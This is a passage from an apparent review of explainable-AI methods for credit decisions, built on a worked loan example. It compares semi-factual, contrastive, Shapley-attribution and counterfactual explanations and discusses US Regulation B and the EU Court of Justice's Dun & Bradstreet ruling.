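Aryal and Keane propose adding the missing reason to the explanation. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. He could have borrowed $65,000, but not $70,000. Their method raises the loan amount in steps and calculates how much each feature contributes to the approval at each step. If another feature's contribution rises as that of the loan amount falls, the method gives that feature as the reason. Mark would hear that he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score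 is fair. The researchers found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals that earlier methods had produced. Maria's formula would not show it, because her debt takes away 10 points whatever she earns, so the bank would need another way to choose the reason.

The researchers ran two small experiments on these explanations, each with 15 people who judged 32 loan scenarios. In the first, participants chose the version with the added reason as more useful in 69% of the scenarios where the bank approved the loan and 80% of those where it refused. In the second, participants saw only plain semi-factuals and preferred the ones the method rated as good, in 69% and 81% of cases. These are clear majorities, but they come from very few people. The version with the reason was also longer, so the first experiment has the same weakness as Ahn and colleagues' design. Neither experiment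 compared semi-factuals with any other kind of explanation.

### Imagined foils and real cases

An explanation can compare Maria with an imagined version of herself or with a real case, such as one of the other applicants or Maria herself last year. Miller's 2021 model of contrastive explanation uses Ylikoski's distinction between foils, which are imagined, and surrogates, which are real. Miller calls questions about foils "counterfactual" and questions about surrogates "bi-factual".

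Miller expresses the two questions in a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. Maria's loan needs only two equations, with income (I) and debt (D) in thousands of dollars and years in the job as Y:

- S = 0.5 × I + 4 × Y − D
- O = "approve" if S is at least 40, and "refuse" otherwise

Roughly, an input value is a cause of the outcome if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Sometimes several values have to change together, and then they form a single cause. By this test, Maria's income, debt and job record are each a cause of her refusal.

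A contrastive cause is a pair of different values for the same variable. The first value helps to cause the fact, and the second helps to cause the foil or surrogate. For a counterfactual question, the second value comes from an imagined situation in which the bank approves Maria. Three possible answers are a debt of 10 versus 2, an income of 60 versus 76, and 3 years in the job versus 5. For a bi-factual question, the second value comes from the other case. The approved applicant has the same income and debt as Maria, so the only answer is 3 years in the job versus 6.

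The comparison with last year shows a weakness in the definition. It correctly picks out Maria's income (60 against 68) and her debt (10 against 0), but it also picks out her job record, which is 3 years this year and was 2 last year. A longer record would have got her the loan this year, and a shorter one would have lost it last year, so each value counts as a cause of its own outcome. But the extra year helped her, so it makes no sense to offer it as a reason for the refusal. This problem doesn't arise in Miller's main example, a program that tells a bee from a fly by its four wings and its stinger. The bank can avoid it by putting last year's values into this year's application one at a time. With last year's debt Maria scores 42 and passes, with last year's income she scores only 36, and with last year's job record she drops to 28.

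Miller also distinguishes a cause from an explanation, which has to tell people something they don't already know. In Miller's general definition, this new information can be about part of the model, such as the fact that the formula counts years in the job.

Bi-factual questions cover more than Ahn and colleagues' opposite-outcome forms. They include questions about why two different cases had the same outcome, which cover the similar-case forms, and questions that compare two versions of the system. If the bank's pass mark had been 30 last month, the bank would have approved Maria then on her present finances, and the right explanation of her refusal would be the new pass mark. Ahn and colleagues' table doesn't include comparisons with an earlier version of the system, so an own-past contrast could wrongly attribute the refusal to a change in Maria's finances.

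### Methods for comparing two real cases

In 2021 Miller knew of no AI research that answered bi-factual questions, although there was demand for it. In a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Miller also complained that most methods for answering "why not?" did not state the difference between the fact and the foil, and that putting two full explanations side by side does not make a contrast.

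That gap has partly closed. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024) presents software that can contrast any two cases, real or imagined, and explain, for example, why a house is valued at $740,222 when another is cheaper. The paper repeats Miller's point that showing two separate explanations is not enough. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that can search for a case that meets the user's conditions but gets a different prediction from the case being explained. It can also search for a single case that contrasts with two others.

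*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) treats Van Bouwel and Weber's O-contrast most directly. It defines an explanation of why two cases had different outcomes as three statements: one that is true of both cases, and one for each case that sets it apart from the other. Each case's own statement, together with the shared one, must guarantee that case's outcome. The three statements should be as short as possible overall. For Maria and the approved applicant, the shared statement is that both earn $60,000 and owe $10,000, and the separate statements are that Maria has 3 years in the job and that the other applicant has 6.

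A short contrast can leave out too much, as the arthropod program's answer about six legs did. The shared statement helps prevent this. Geibinger and colleagues use the example of explaining why one animal is a cat and another a dog. "Cannot fly" doesn't distinguish them, but it may belong in the shared statement because it separates both from crows. In Maria's case, the shared statement would make clear that 6 years in the job is enough for someone with her income and debt, but not for everyone.

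But finding the shortest answer is hard. The researchers proved that the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. They wrote software for three related problems, two of them about imagined foils, but not for this one. Progress since 2021 is clearest for comparisons between two separate cases. A bank could give Maria's two applications to a tool that compares cases, but a general comparison doesn't take into account that both are hers.

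### Schemes with other axes

All six of Ahn and colleagues' forms are written for the person the decision affects. Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*, add audience as an axis. They study recommender systems, which suggest things such as songs or research papers, and consider both the consumers who receive suggestions and the providers whose work is suggested. Their second axis is scope, which covers whether an item appears in a list, how high it ranks, or a pattern across many items. The third is the source of the comparison, which can be one consumer's recommendations, those of different consumers, or one provider's items.

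These axes give 18 combinations, and the researchers leave half of them blank because they would probably breach privacy or business confidentiality. One of the blanks is an other-person contrast that tells a consumer why the system recommended something to another user and not to them, which would reveal part of that user's profile. Maria's bank would face the same difficulty, since telling her about the approved applicant would disclose that person's income, debt and job history. Even if the bank withheld the name, Maria might recognise a colleague. A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem because it needs nobody else's data.

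Varasteh and colleagues treat changes over time as patterns, and one of their examples complicates the idea of explaining a decision by comparing users with their own past. A mathematics student asks why a website has started to recommend papers on machine learning. It does so because researchers in that field have begun to cite the student's work. The student's interests haven't changed, so comparing the student's past and present would not reveal the cause. Varasteh and colleagues use only hypothetical examples, and they propose directions for research but do not build or test a system.

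*Explanation Ontology* covers much more than comparisons. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) designed this formal vocabulary to help software designers decide which explanations a system should offer. It has nine types of explanation, each with a typical question. Three overlap with Ahn and colleagues' forms: contrastive ("why A over B?"), counterfactual ("what if this input were different?") and case-based ("where else has this recommendation applied?"). The other six include explanations from scientific evidence, from statistics and from the steps the system followed. When the researchers studied what clinicians needed from a system for diabetes care, explanations from everyday knowledge and from the patient's wider circumstances made up more than half. The study was small, with three specialists in its first part, but it suggests experts often want something other than a comparison.

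*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by what they help people to change. It separates explanations of a model's inner workings from those of its place in society, and explanations of a single output from those of the model's general behaviour. All the answers Maria might hear concern a single output, so none would help a regulator who wanted to know whether the bank should use the formula at all.

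### Disputes over terms

Researchers define "counterfactual" and "contrastive" differently. Ahn and colleagues classify "Had you owed $2,000 instead of $10,000, you would have got the loan" as a counterfactual explanation, but also count it among the contrastive strategies. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) separates the two terms. It reserves "contrastive" for explanations of why the fact occurred and the foil didn't, and "counterfactual" for statements of what would have produced the foil. Miller uses "counterfactual" for a type of question, and calls an answer contrastive only if it states the difference, as the loan example does by giving both amounts.

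In formal logic, "contrastive" has a narrower meaning. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change would alter the prediction. For Maria, "debt" alone would qualify, and so would "income" or "years in the job"; the explanation doesn't have to give a new amount. Geibinger and colleagues note that other researchers call the same thing a counterfactual explanation or a necessary reason. In *ReasonX*, a contrastive example is a whole second case.

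"Counterfactual" also has more than one definition. Ahn and colleagues require the outcome to change, while Chari and colleagues require only different inputs. Under the second definition, "even if you had earned $70,000" would qualify, although the outcome stays the same. Aryal and Keane likewise treat such semi-factuals as a special kind of counterfactual. "Factual" has two meanings as well. *Alterfactual Explanations* uses it for similar-case explanations, and *ReasonX* uses it for a rule that leads to the actual prediction.

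Varasteh and colleagues chose "comparative" as a synonym for Miller's "contrastive" because "contrastive" had acquired a specific meaning in explainable AI. But they define it as a comparison of two different outcomes, so the refused applicant who resembles Maria would not count, although most people would call that a comparison. Of two experiments on "contrastive explanations", one may therefore have tested a list of features and the other a description of a real person. Readers need to see the explanations shown to participants to know whether the results conflict.

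## What does an explanation say when it makes no comparison?

A complete explanation lists all the reasons for a decision and leaves any comparing to the reader. Participants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues rated it highly overall. It suits a plain-fact question, such as the journalist's about Maria's refusal, because the question has no foil to help the bank choose among the causes.

An explanation without a comparison also suits people who suspect several causes at once. In the researchers' loan scenario, a 67-year-old retiree called Jane asks whether a bank refused her a home renovation loan because of her age, her retirement or something else in her profile. If the bank compared her with an approved applicant who had a better credit score, she would learn that the credit score mattered, but not whether her age had counted too. A complete list of the factors the system used would answer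 her question.

Someone with a complete explanation can also work out the comparisons. If Maria had the formula, the pass mark and her own figures, she could calculate how much less debt or more income would have got her the loan. She could also see why the applicant with 6 years in the job passed. But she could not reconstruct the formula from any single comparison. However, many models have no short formula that she could be given.

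### Dividing an output among the features

For such models, researchers often use feature attribution, which lists how much each feature raised or lowered the output. Many attribution methods rely on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff comes from the model's output.

The calculation starts with a reference case and turns it into Maria's case one feature at a time, recording how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features have already changed, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

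Shapley value of a feature = average over all orders of [v(earlier features and this one) − v(earlier features)]

In this formula, v is the model's output when the features in the brackets have Maria's values and the rest have the reference values.

The order doesn't affect Maria's score, because each feature adds or subtracts its points separately, but it does affect the bank's decision. Suppose the reference case is an applicant who earns $50,000, has 5 years in the job, owes $5,000 and so passes with exactly 40 points. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

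| Order of changes | Score at each step | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income, years, debt | 40, 45, 37, 32 | Years −1 |
| Income, debt, years | 40, 45, 40, 32 | Years −1 |
| Years, income, debt | 40, 32, 37, 32 | Years −1 |
| Years, debt, income | 40, 32, 27, 32 | Years −1 |
| Debt, income, years | 40, 35, 40, 32 | Debt −1, income +1, years −1 |
| Debt, years, income | 40, 35, 27, 32 | Debt −1 |

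The average contributions over the six orders are −5/6 for job length, −2/6 for debt and +1/6 for income. They add up to −1, the whole difference between approval and refusal.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explain that the method is so popular because it is the only one that meets four conditions: a feature that never affects the payoff gets nothing, features that always have the same effect get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. Some researchers have speculated that no other method would satisfy European data protection law. The four conditions determine how to divide a difference among the features, but someone still has to choose which difference to divide.

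### Two reference points for one refusal

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal, both under the CFPB's two methods described earlier and with Shapley values. Suppose, with new averages, that all the bank's applicants and those it barely approved both average 40 points, so Maria is 8 points below both averages.

| Feature | Maria | Average applicant | Maria's gap in points | Average barely approved applicant | Maria's gap in points |
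|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $50,000 | +5 | $70,000 | −5 |
| Years in the job | 3 | 5 | −8 | 3.5 | −2 |
| Debt | $10,000 | $5,000 | −5 | $9,000 | −1 |
| Score | 32 | 40 | −8 | 40 | −8 |

Because the formula is a sum, the gaps are also the Shapley values. Compared with the average applicant, Maria's main problem is her short time in the job, and her income counts in her favour. Compared with the barely approved applicant, her main problem is her income, and this explanation is as correct as the first.

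Explaining the yes-or-no decision is less informative when Maria is compared with the second group. The average barely approved applicant has no points to spare, and each of Maria's three values is worse, so whichever feature is changed to her value first causes the refusal. Each feature therefore gets −1/3, and the bank has no main reason to report.

Merrick and Taly found a milder effect in a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28, which led to a refusal. Compared with all applicants, whose average was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each added 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts added 0.11 and the other three added 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recent accounts were the main reason in both comparisons,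 and the other contributions rose partly because the gap to explain was larger, at 0.23 instead of 0.14. Still, anyone who saw only the first list would think that three of the model's five features had not affected the score.

They conclude that the person asking should choose the reference deliberately. For example, someone who wants to know why grading software gave an essay a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, not with every essay submitted. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly largely assumes that people who ask about a prediction have a contrasting outcome in mind.

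When no comparison is chosen, attribution methods often default to the average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the resulting list of attributions as an answer to "why this output rather than the average one?" and objects that the average may not correspond to any real case. For example, if a bank approves 60% of its applicants, the average decision is 0.6, which no one could have expected as a decision.

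The reference can also be a changed version of the same person, which *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) lists among the common variants. If the reference is Maria with a debt of $2,000, its score is 40, and the whole shortfall of 8 is attributed to debt. Her income and job record get no share because a feature with the same value in both cases cannot change the output, a point that *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses in its proofs. An attribution with this reference gives the same cause as the bank's counterfactual explanation. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (Sharma, Li and Jiao, 2022) uses an earlier moment as the reference to explain why an advertising system's output changed.

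### When the reference misleads

An unsuitable reference can make an attribution useless even when the arithmetic is right. Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year. One method drew its reference values evenly from all possible values, so nearly all the imaginary people it used for comparison had capital gains. It therefore attributed one person's low prediction almost entirely to having no capital gains, although over 90% of the people in the data had none either.

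Some methods can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In another of their examples, a removals company's model recommends every man and no women. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. If a recommendation counts as 1 and no recommendation as 0, the average is 0.9, so a man who lifts well gets 0.1 more than average. The original form of SHAP, a popular attribution method, credits 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well. This is because it fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones, and everyone who lifts well in this data is a man. Another version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and it credits all 0.1 to being male.

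The first list would seriously mislead a woman who suspected discrimination. *Rational Shapley Values* still considers the method behind it better suited to explaining the wider system that the data describe, since mixing values freely can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the job. But Jane and Maria want to know what the model did, and for that purpose the paper prefers to mix values freely.

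Averages can also hide important features. If half of the reference group had 1 year in the job and half had 5, Maria's 3 years would gain her 8 points against the first half and lose her 8 against the second, so job length would seem not to matter on average. Merrick and Taly found this pattern in a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of day contributed only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210, but it made the largest contribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

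The computation adds some uncertainty of its own. Three features can change in 6 orders, but ten can change in more than 3.6 million, so software usually samples the orders, the reference cases or both. With 100 reference cases, the estimated contribution of the hour was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so someone who saw only the first estimate might have got the direction wrong.

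### The principal reasons for a refusal in US law

American lenders also have to choose a reference. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot simply tell Maria that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation gives the two methods of choosing the principal reasons. It describes the people who only just passed as "applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score".

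For a formula that adds up points, these gaps are the same as those in Maria's table. Income is her main reason when she is compared with people who only just passed, but comparing her with all applicants makes job length the main reason, followed by debt, and rules out income because hers is above average. Under the commentary, a lender can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to "either of these methods", so it doesn't have to reconcile the two. The lender is also allowed to calculate the averages while developing the system, so the bank could be comparing Maria with people who applied years before her.

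Maria would probably not learn any of this. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and the commentary gives the example of writing "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the lender wrote only "length of employment", she could not tell that a different group would have led to a different reason.

These provisions remained in place after two changes to Regulation B in 2026. The first, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes liability for neutral lending policies that have unequal effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The rule does not amend the section on refusal notices or its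 commentary, but it may make accurate reasons more important, because applicants can no longer base a claim under the regulation on unequal effects alone.

The second change, which the CFPB issued on May 1, concerns the data lenders collect about small-business loans. *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's overview of the regulation, explains that this data will no longer include the reasons for refusals, but still lists notices to applicants among the regulation's topics. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued on October 29 over the April rule's three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

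### Is every attribution a comparison?

Merrick and Taly interpret attributions as contrastive explanations, which account for the difference between a prediction and the reference predictions. This seems right for Shapley values, because a model usually cannot run with a feature missing. To find out what Maria's income contributed, the bank has to replace it with another income.

The bank's complete explanation looks like an exception. Its 30 points for income, 12 for job length and −10 for debt come with no mention of anyone else. Yet these figures are the differences between Maria and an applicant with no income, no time in the job and no debt, who would score 0. That reference point is easy to overlook, but the list depends on it. Suppose the bank gave everyone 40 points to start with and deducted 4 for each year by which they fell short of 10 years in the job:

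score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 4 × (10 − years) − debt

Every applicant would score the same as before. Maria is 7 years short, so her list would read 40 points to start with, 30 for income, −28 for job length and −10 for debt. The total is still 32, but her job length, which had added 12 points, is now her largest deduction. So the points that the complete explanation assigns to each feature depend on a comparison, even though the explanation doesn't state it.

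The rule itself is a better candidate for an explanation that compares Maria with nothing. The bank could tell her, "We add half your income in thousands to four times your years in the job, subtract your debt in thousands, and refuse anyone who gets less than 40. You get 32." The two versions of the formula are the same rule, since both give any applicant the same score. The rule and Maria's three figures guarantee the refusal, and the bank can state them without choosing an average, another applicant or a starting point.

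Some reasons are simple enough to state without a comparison or any arithmetic. If a bank automatically refuses minors, it can explain a refusal by giving that rule and the applicant's age. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic refusal, which they can identify without a reference group.

The universal claim holds for attributions, which divide an outcome among features, but not for every explanation. A defender of the claim could reply that the rule compares Maria's 32 with the pass mark of 40, but the pass mark is a standard rather than another case. The comparison also doesn't select some of her features as reasons and leave out others.

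The rule doesn't rank the reasons, which is a practical weakness. If Maria asks which reason mattered most, the bank again needs a reference point to answer her. She can at least read the rule and choose a reference herself. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees also has a rule, but almost nobody could follow it, and a list of reasons short enough to read would depend on a reference that somebody else had chosen.

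## How does an explanation compare a decision with the opposite outcome?

A bank can run a model as often as it likes, even if the model's rule is too complex to follow. It can change Maria's figures until the model approves her, then tell her what it changed. This is a counterfactual explanation. The bank can also search its records for someone like her who got the loan, which gives her an other-person contrast. Either way, the bank has to decide what counts as a small difference.

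### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions and showed how to compute them. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan because their income is £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. The ideal counterfactual explanation changes the values as little as possible.

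An explanation that compares a decision with the opposite outcome can help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They don't need to know how the model works inside, so a company can explain a neural network's decision without describing millions of weights.

Maria is 8 points short of the pass mark, and many changes would make up the difference. An income of $76,000 would do, and so would 5 years in the job or a debt of $2,000. Mixtures work too, such as an income of $68,000 with 4 years in the job. Wachter and colleagues choose among the possibilities by making this sum as small as they can:

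λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Maria's real data, x′ is the changed data, f(x′) is the score the model gives the changed data, y′ is the target score (40 for Maria), and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from Maria's real data. The number λ sets how heavily the first term counts, and the search raises it step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

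To find an input that would get the opposite outcome, the method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, which is the reverse of training. Wachter and colleagues found that any software able to train the model seemed to work equally well for this search.

### How to measure a small change

The answer depends heavily on the distance d. Suppose the bank calculates d by adding up the changes in Maria's figures, with money in thousands of dollars and job length in years. Two more years in the job is then a change of 2, the smallest of her three options. If the bank recorded job length in months instead, the same two years would be a change of 24, and reducing her debt would be the smallest change.

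Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people differ on that feature, so that the result doesn't depend on units. To calculate the MAD for income, the bank finds its applicants' median income, then each applicant's distance from that median, then the median of those distances. Suppose the MAD is $20,000 for income, 2 years for job length and $5,000 for debt.

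| Way of measuring | Income up to $76,000 | Job length up to 5 years | Debt down to $2,000 | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars and years | 16 | 2 | 8 | Job length |
| Thousands of dollars and months | 16 | 24 | 8 | Debt |
| Divided by the MAD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Income |

Each way of measuring gives a different "nearest" counterfactual, although Maria and the formula are the same in all three.

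Adding up the sizes of the changes tends to produce short explanations. On the MAD scale, one unit of income is worth 10 points, one unit of job length 8 and one unit of debt 5. Changing income gains the most points per unit, so the search changes only income. If the bank squared the changes before adding them, one large change would add more to the distance than several small ones with the same total. The search would then raise Maria's income to about $68,500 and her job length to about 3.7 years, and lower her debt to about $8,900. She would pass, but she would have to remember three changes instead of one.

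The version that changes only income shows the effect of λ. When λ is 0.01, the best answer is an income of $66,000, which scores 35. At 0.1 it is $75,000, which scores 39.5, and at 1 it is $75,900, which scores 39.95. As λ increases, the score approaches the pass mark without reaching it, so the bank has to round the income up and check that the result would be an approval.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to distance in a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance by squaring the raw changes, the student needed an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, more than twice the top of the usual four-point scale. Grade averages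 span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large jump in grades added little to the distance. After they adjusted for the spread of each feature, the student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. When they used absolute changes divided by the MAD, the student needed an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

The same experiment shows that a counterfactual can omit a factor the model uses. With the MAD measure, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the model used race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race, although the model was the same. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged is no evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

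### From a possible change to a feasible one

The sum itself can produce an impossible answer. The law school data coded race as 0 or 1, but in one run the search gave a student a race of −1.0. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer answer. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept every variable within the range found in the training data. Maria's bank would need a similar limit on debt. To reach 40 points by changing only their debt, an applicant with an income of $60,000, 1 year in the job and $5,000 of debt would have to owe minus $6,000.

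Limits on single features still allow impossible combinations of features. Wachter and colleagues compare their search for counterfactuals with adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a model mislabel it. The mathematics is nearly the same, and the altered images seem to fool the model because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual can likewise describe a case that could not exist, so they consider it at least as important for the changed case to be possible as for it to be close to the original.

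Feasibility is a stricter requirement because it depends on the person. An income of $76,000 is possible, but Maria may have no way to earn it. The MAD makes income the nearest change because applicants' incomes differ widely, but it doesn't measure how easily one applicant can get a raise. Maria can increase her job length only by waiting.

Features are also linked by cause and effect, but a counterfactual by definition holds everything else constant. This can make its advice fail, as in Barocas and colleagues' example of the new job, which raises pay but resets job length. The links can also work in Maria's favour. Suppose she pays off $2,000 of debt every year. According to the counterfactual, she needs two more years in the job, but each year adds 4 points for job length and 2 for lower debt, so she would pass after 16 months. A method that accounts for such links searches over actions,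 such as staying or changing jobs, and works out how each one affects all the features. It needs a causal model to do this, which in Maria's case would include how fast she repays her debt.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. Counterfactuals are meant partly to help people find mistakes in their data, and these mistakes are usually independent of one another. If the bank had recorded a debt of $10,000 when Maria owed $2,000, correcting the record would not change her income or her time in her job. They also argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to laypeople. This defence works well when somebody wants to understand or contest a past decision, because nothing in the world has to change. It is weaker for advice, because following the advice will have causal effects even if the method ignored them.

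Later methods have mostly tried to offer a better choice of answers. DiCE, a tool from 2020, looks for counterfactuals that are close to the real case but different from one another. In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?* (2021), Forrest, Sripada and colleagues adapted an algorithm that imitates the immune system. It starts with a varied set of changed cases, makes copies that all get the wanted result, and alters the copies at random, making smaller changes to those already closest to the real case. It then discards any case that closely resembles a better one and adds some new random cases to keep the set varied. In a small preliminary test, participants did about equally well with this tool and with DiCE.

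By 2025 a model's complexity was no longer much of an obstacle to producing counterfactuals. In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) name DiCE among the methods that can produce them for any type of scoring model. *ReasonX*, the 2026 tool that searches for a contrasting case under conditions the user sets, could let Maria rule out a higher income and ask which other changes would reverse the decision. Maria, who knows most about what is feasible for her, would make that judgment herself. The tool does not replace a causal model, though, because she could add the condition that a new job resets her job length only if she already knew that it does.

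### The nearest unlike neighbour

The bank can search only among real applicants, so it doesn't have to invent a person. The closest case with a different outcome is called the nearest unlike neighbour. To find Maria's, the bank measures the distance from her to each approved applicant and picks the closest. Suppose its records hold five people, and it uses the MAD distance again.

| Applicant | Income | Years in the job | Debt | Score | Outcome | Distance from Maria |
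|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $58,000 | 3 | $11,000 | 30 | Refused | 0.3 |
| B | $60,000 | 5 | $10,000 | 40 | Approved | 1.0 |
| C | $72,000 | 4 | $9,000 | 43 | Approved | 1.3 |
| D | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 | 44 | Approved | 1.5 |
| E | $58,000 | 4 | $2,000 | 43 | Approved | 2.2 |

Applicant A resembles Maria most but got the same result, so A would suit a similar-case explanation. Her nearest unlike neighbour is B.

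The bank then compares the two applications feature by feature and drops whatever matches to find the difference, following Lipton's difference condition. B has the same income and debt as Maria, so only job length differs, and the bank can tell her, "We approved an applicant with your income and debt who had 5 years in the job."

Few real neighbours are as similar to an applicant as B is to Maria. If B had never applied, the nearest would be C, who has higher pay, a longer job record and less debt. Listing all three differences would be accurate, but Maria would not learn which ones mattered. The bank could find out by copying C's values into her application. With C's income she would score 38, with C's job length 36 and with C's debt 33, so no single difference is enough. With both C's income and C's job length she would score 42, so the bank could leave the debt out of its explanation.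 But nobody in the records earns $72,000 with 4 years in the job and a debt of $10,000, so this shorter explanation again relies on an imagined Maria.

A real neighbour's combination of features certainly exists, but the neighbour may be farther away than necessary. A search for counterfactuals can consider every possible applicant, including all the real ones, so on the same distance measure its best answer is never farther away than the nearest unlike neighbour. For Maria, the best counterfactual is at a distance of 0.8 and the nearest unlike neighbour is at 1.0. If D were the only approved applicant in the records, the comparison would suggest that Maria needed 6 years in the job when 5 would be enough. The gap is likely to be larger in models with dozens of features, because fewer applicants will match on nearly all of them.

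A bank that uses real neighbours also has to protect their privacy, and it should check that its current model would still approve them. Otherwise the only difference between two applicants may be that one applied before the rules changed.

### Can people rely on a counterfactual?

Because a counterfactual describes the smallest change that works, it leaves no margin for error. If Maria reduced her debt to exactly $2,000 and then owed another $100 in interest, she would score 39.9 and the bank would refuse her again. The bank could set a target above the pass mark, but that can rule out some options. With a target of 44, even paying off her whole debt would not be enough, since it would raise her score only to 42.

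Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen based on what they can change. For contesting a decision, the smallest change is often enough. If Maria hears that she would have got the loan with a debt of $2,000, and she really owes $2,000, she knows which entry to dispute.

A more serious problem is that the company can choose the counterfactual that suits it. Barocas and colleagues worried that a lender would explain its most profitable loan, but a lender has the same freedom when it explains a decision about a single loan. Maria's bank could tell her about her income, her time in her job or her debt, and defend any of them as the nearest counterfactual by choosing a suitable distance measure from the first table. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that the company has a clear conflict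 of interest, because a more candid explanation might expose flaws in its model or help someone sue. Consumers and outside observers cannot easily detect what the company has left out, because they cannot run the model themselves.

Requiring several counterfactuals would help only a little if the company still chose them all. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, with access to the model and the power to produce standardised explanations on request. That seems the better remedy because it takes the choice away from the company. A fixed distance measure would also help, because the company couldn't adjust it to get the answer it wanted.

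Companies may object that more counterfactuals would reveal their trade secrets, and for a formula as simple as the one in Maria's case, they would be right. Her three options show that $16,000 of income, 2 years in the job and $8,000 of debt are worth the same number of points. If she knew that the score was a weighted sum of these three features, she could work out the whole rule. Langenbucher and Bauer argue that explanations of a single person's result typically don't let anyone reconstruct the full model. This is plausible for complex models, which can behave differently for other applicants, so trade secrecy is a weaker reason for giving only one counterfactual when the model is complex.

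The model may also change before the person can act. Wachter and colleagues describe their advice as "based on the current decision-making model", and advice that takes years to follow is the most likely to be out of date. Maria would score 40 if she waited two years, but if the bank had raised its pass mark to 44 by then, it would refuse her even though she had followed its advice. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but then it might have to lend to people whom a better model had identified as bad risks. This objection applies only to advice, because the counterfactual would still be a true account of why the bank refused her the first time.

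### The Court of Justice on "a different result"

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations companies could give anyway. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of the Austrian phone customer, that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result.

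The credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet told a woman that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy. Yet a phone company had refused her because of the firm's assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure that led to the actual result, including why that result differed from what it had shown her.

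The judgment states that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual explanation, but this sentence does not oblige any company to give one, and "inter alia" leaves room for other kinds of explanation. Langenbucher and Bauer quote the sentence as stating that such information "will be transparent enough", which is firmer than the official English text. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment requires companies to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" and does not mention counterfactuals.

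The explanation has to make clear which personal data the company used, and a single counterfactual may not do that. If the bank tells Maria, "Had you owed $2,000 instead of $10,000, you would have got the loan," she learns that it used her debt, but not that it also used her income and job length. Giving one counterfactual for each feature would come closer to meeting the requirement.

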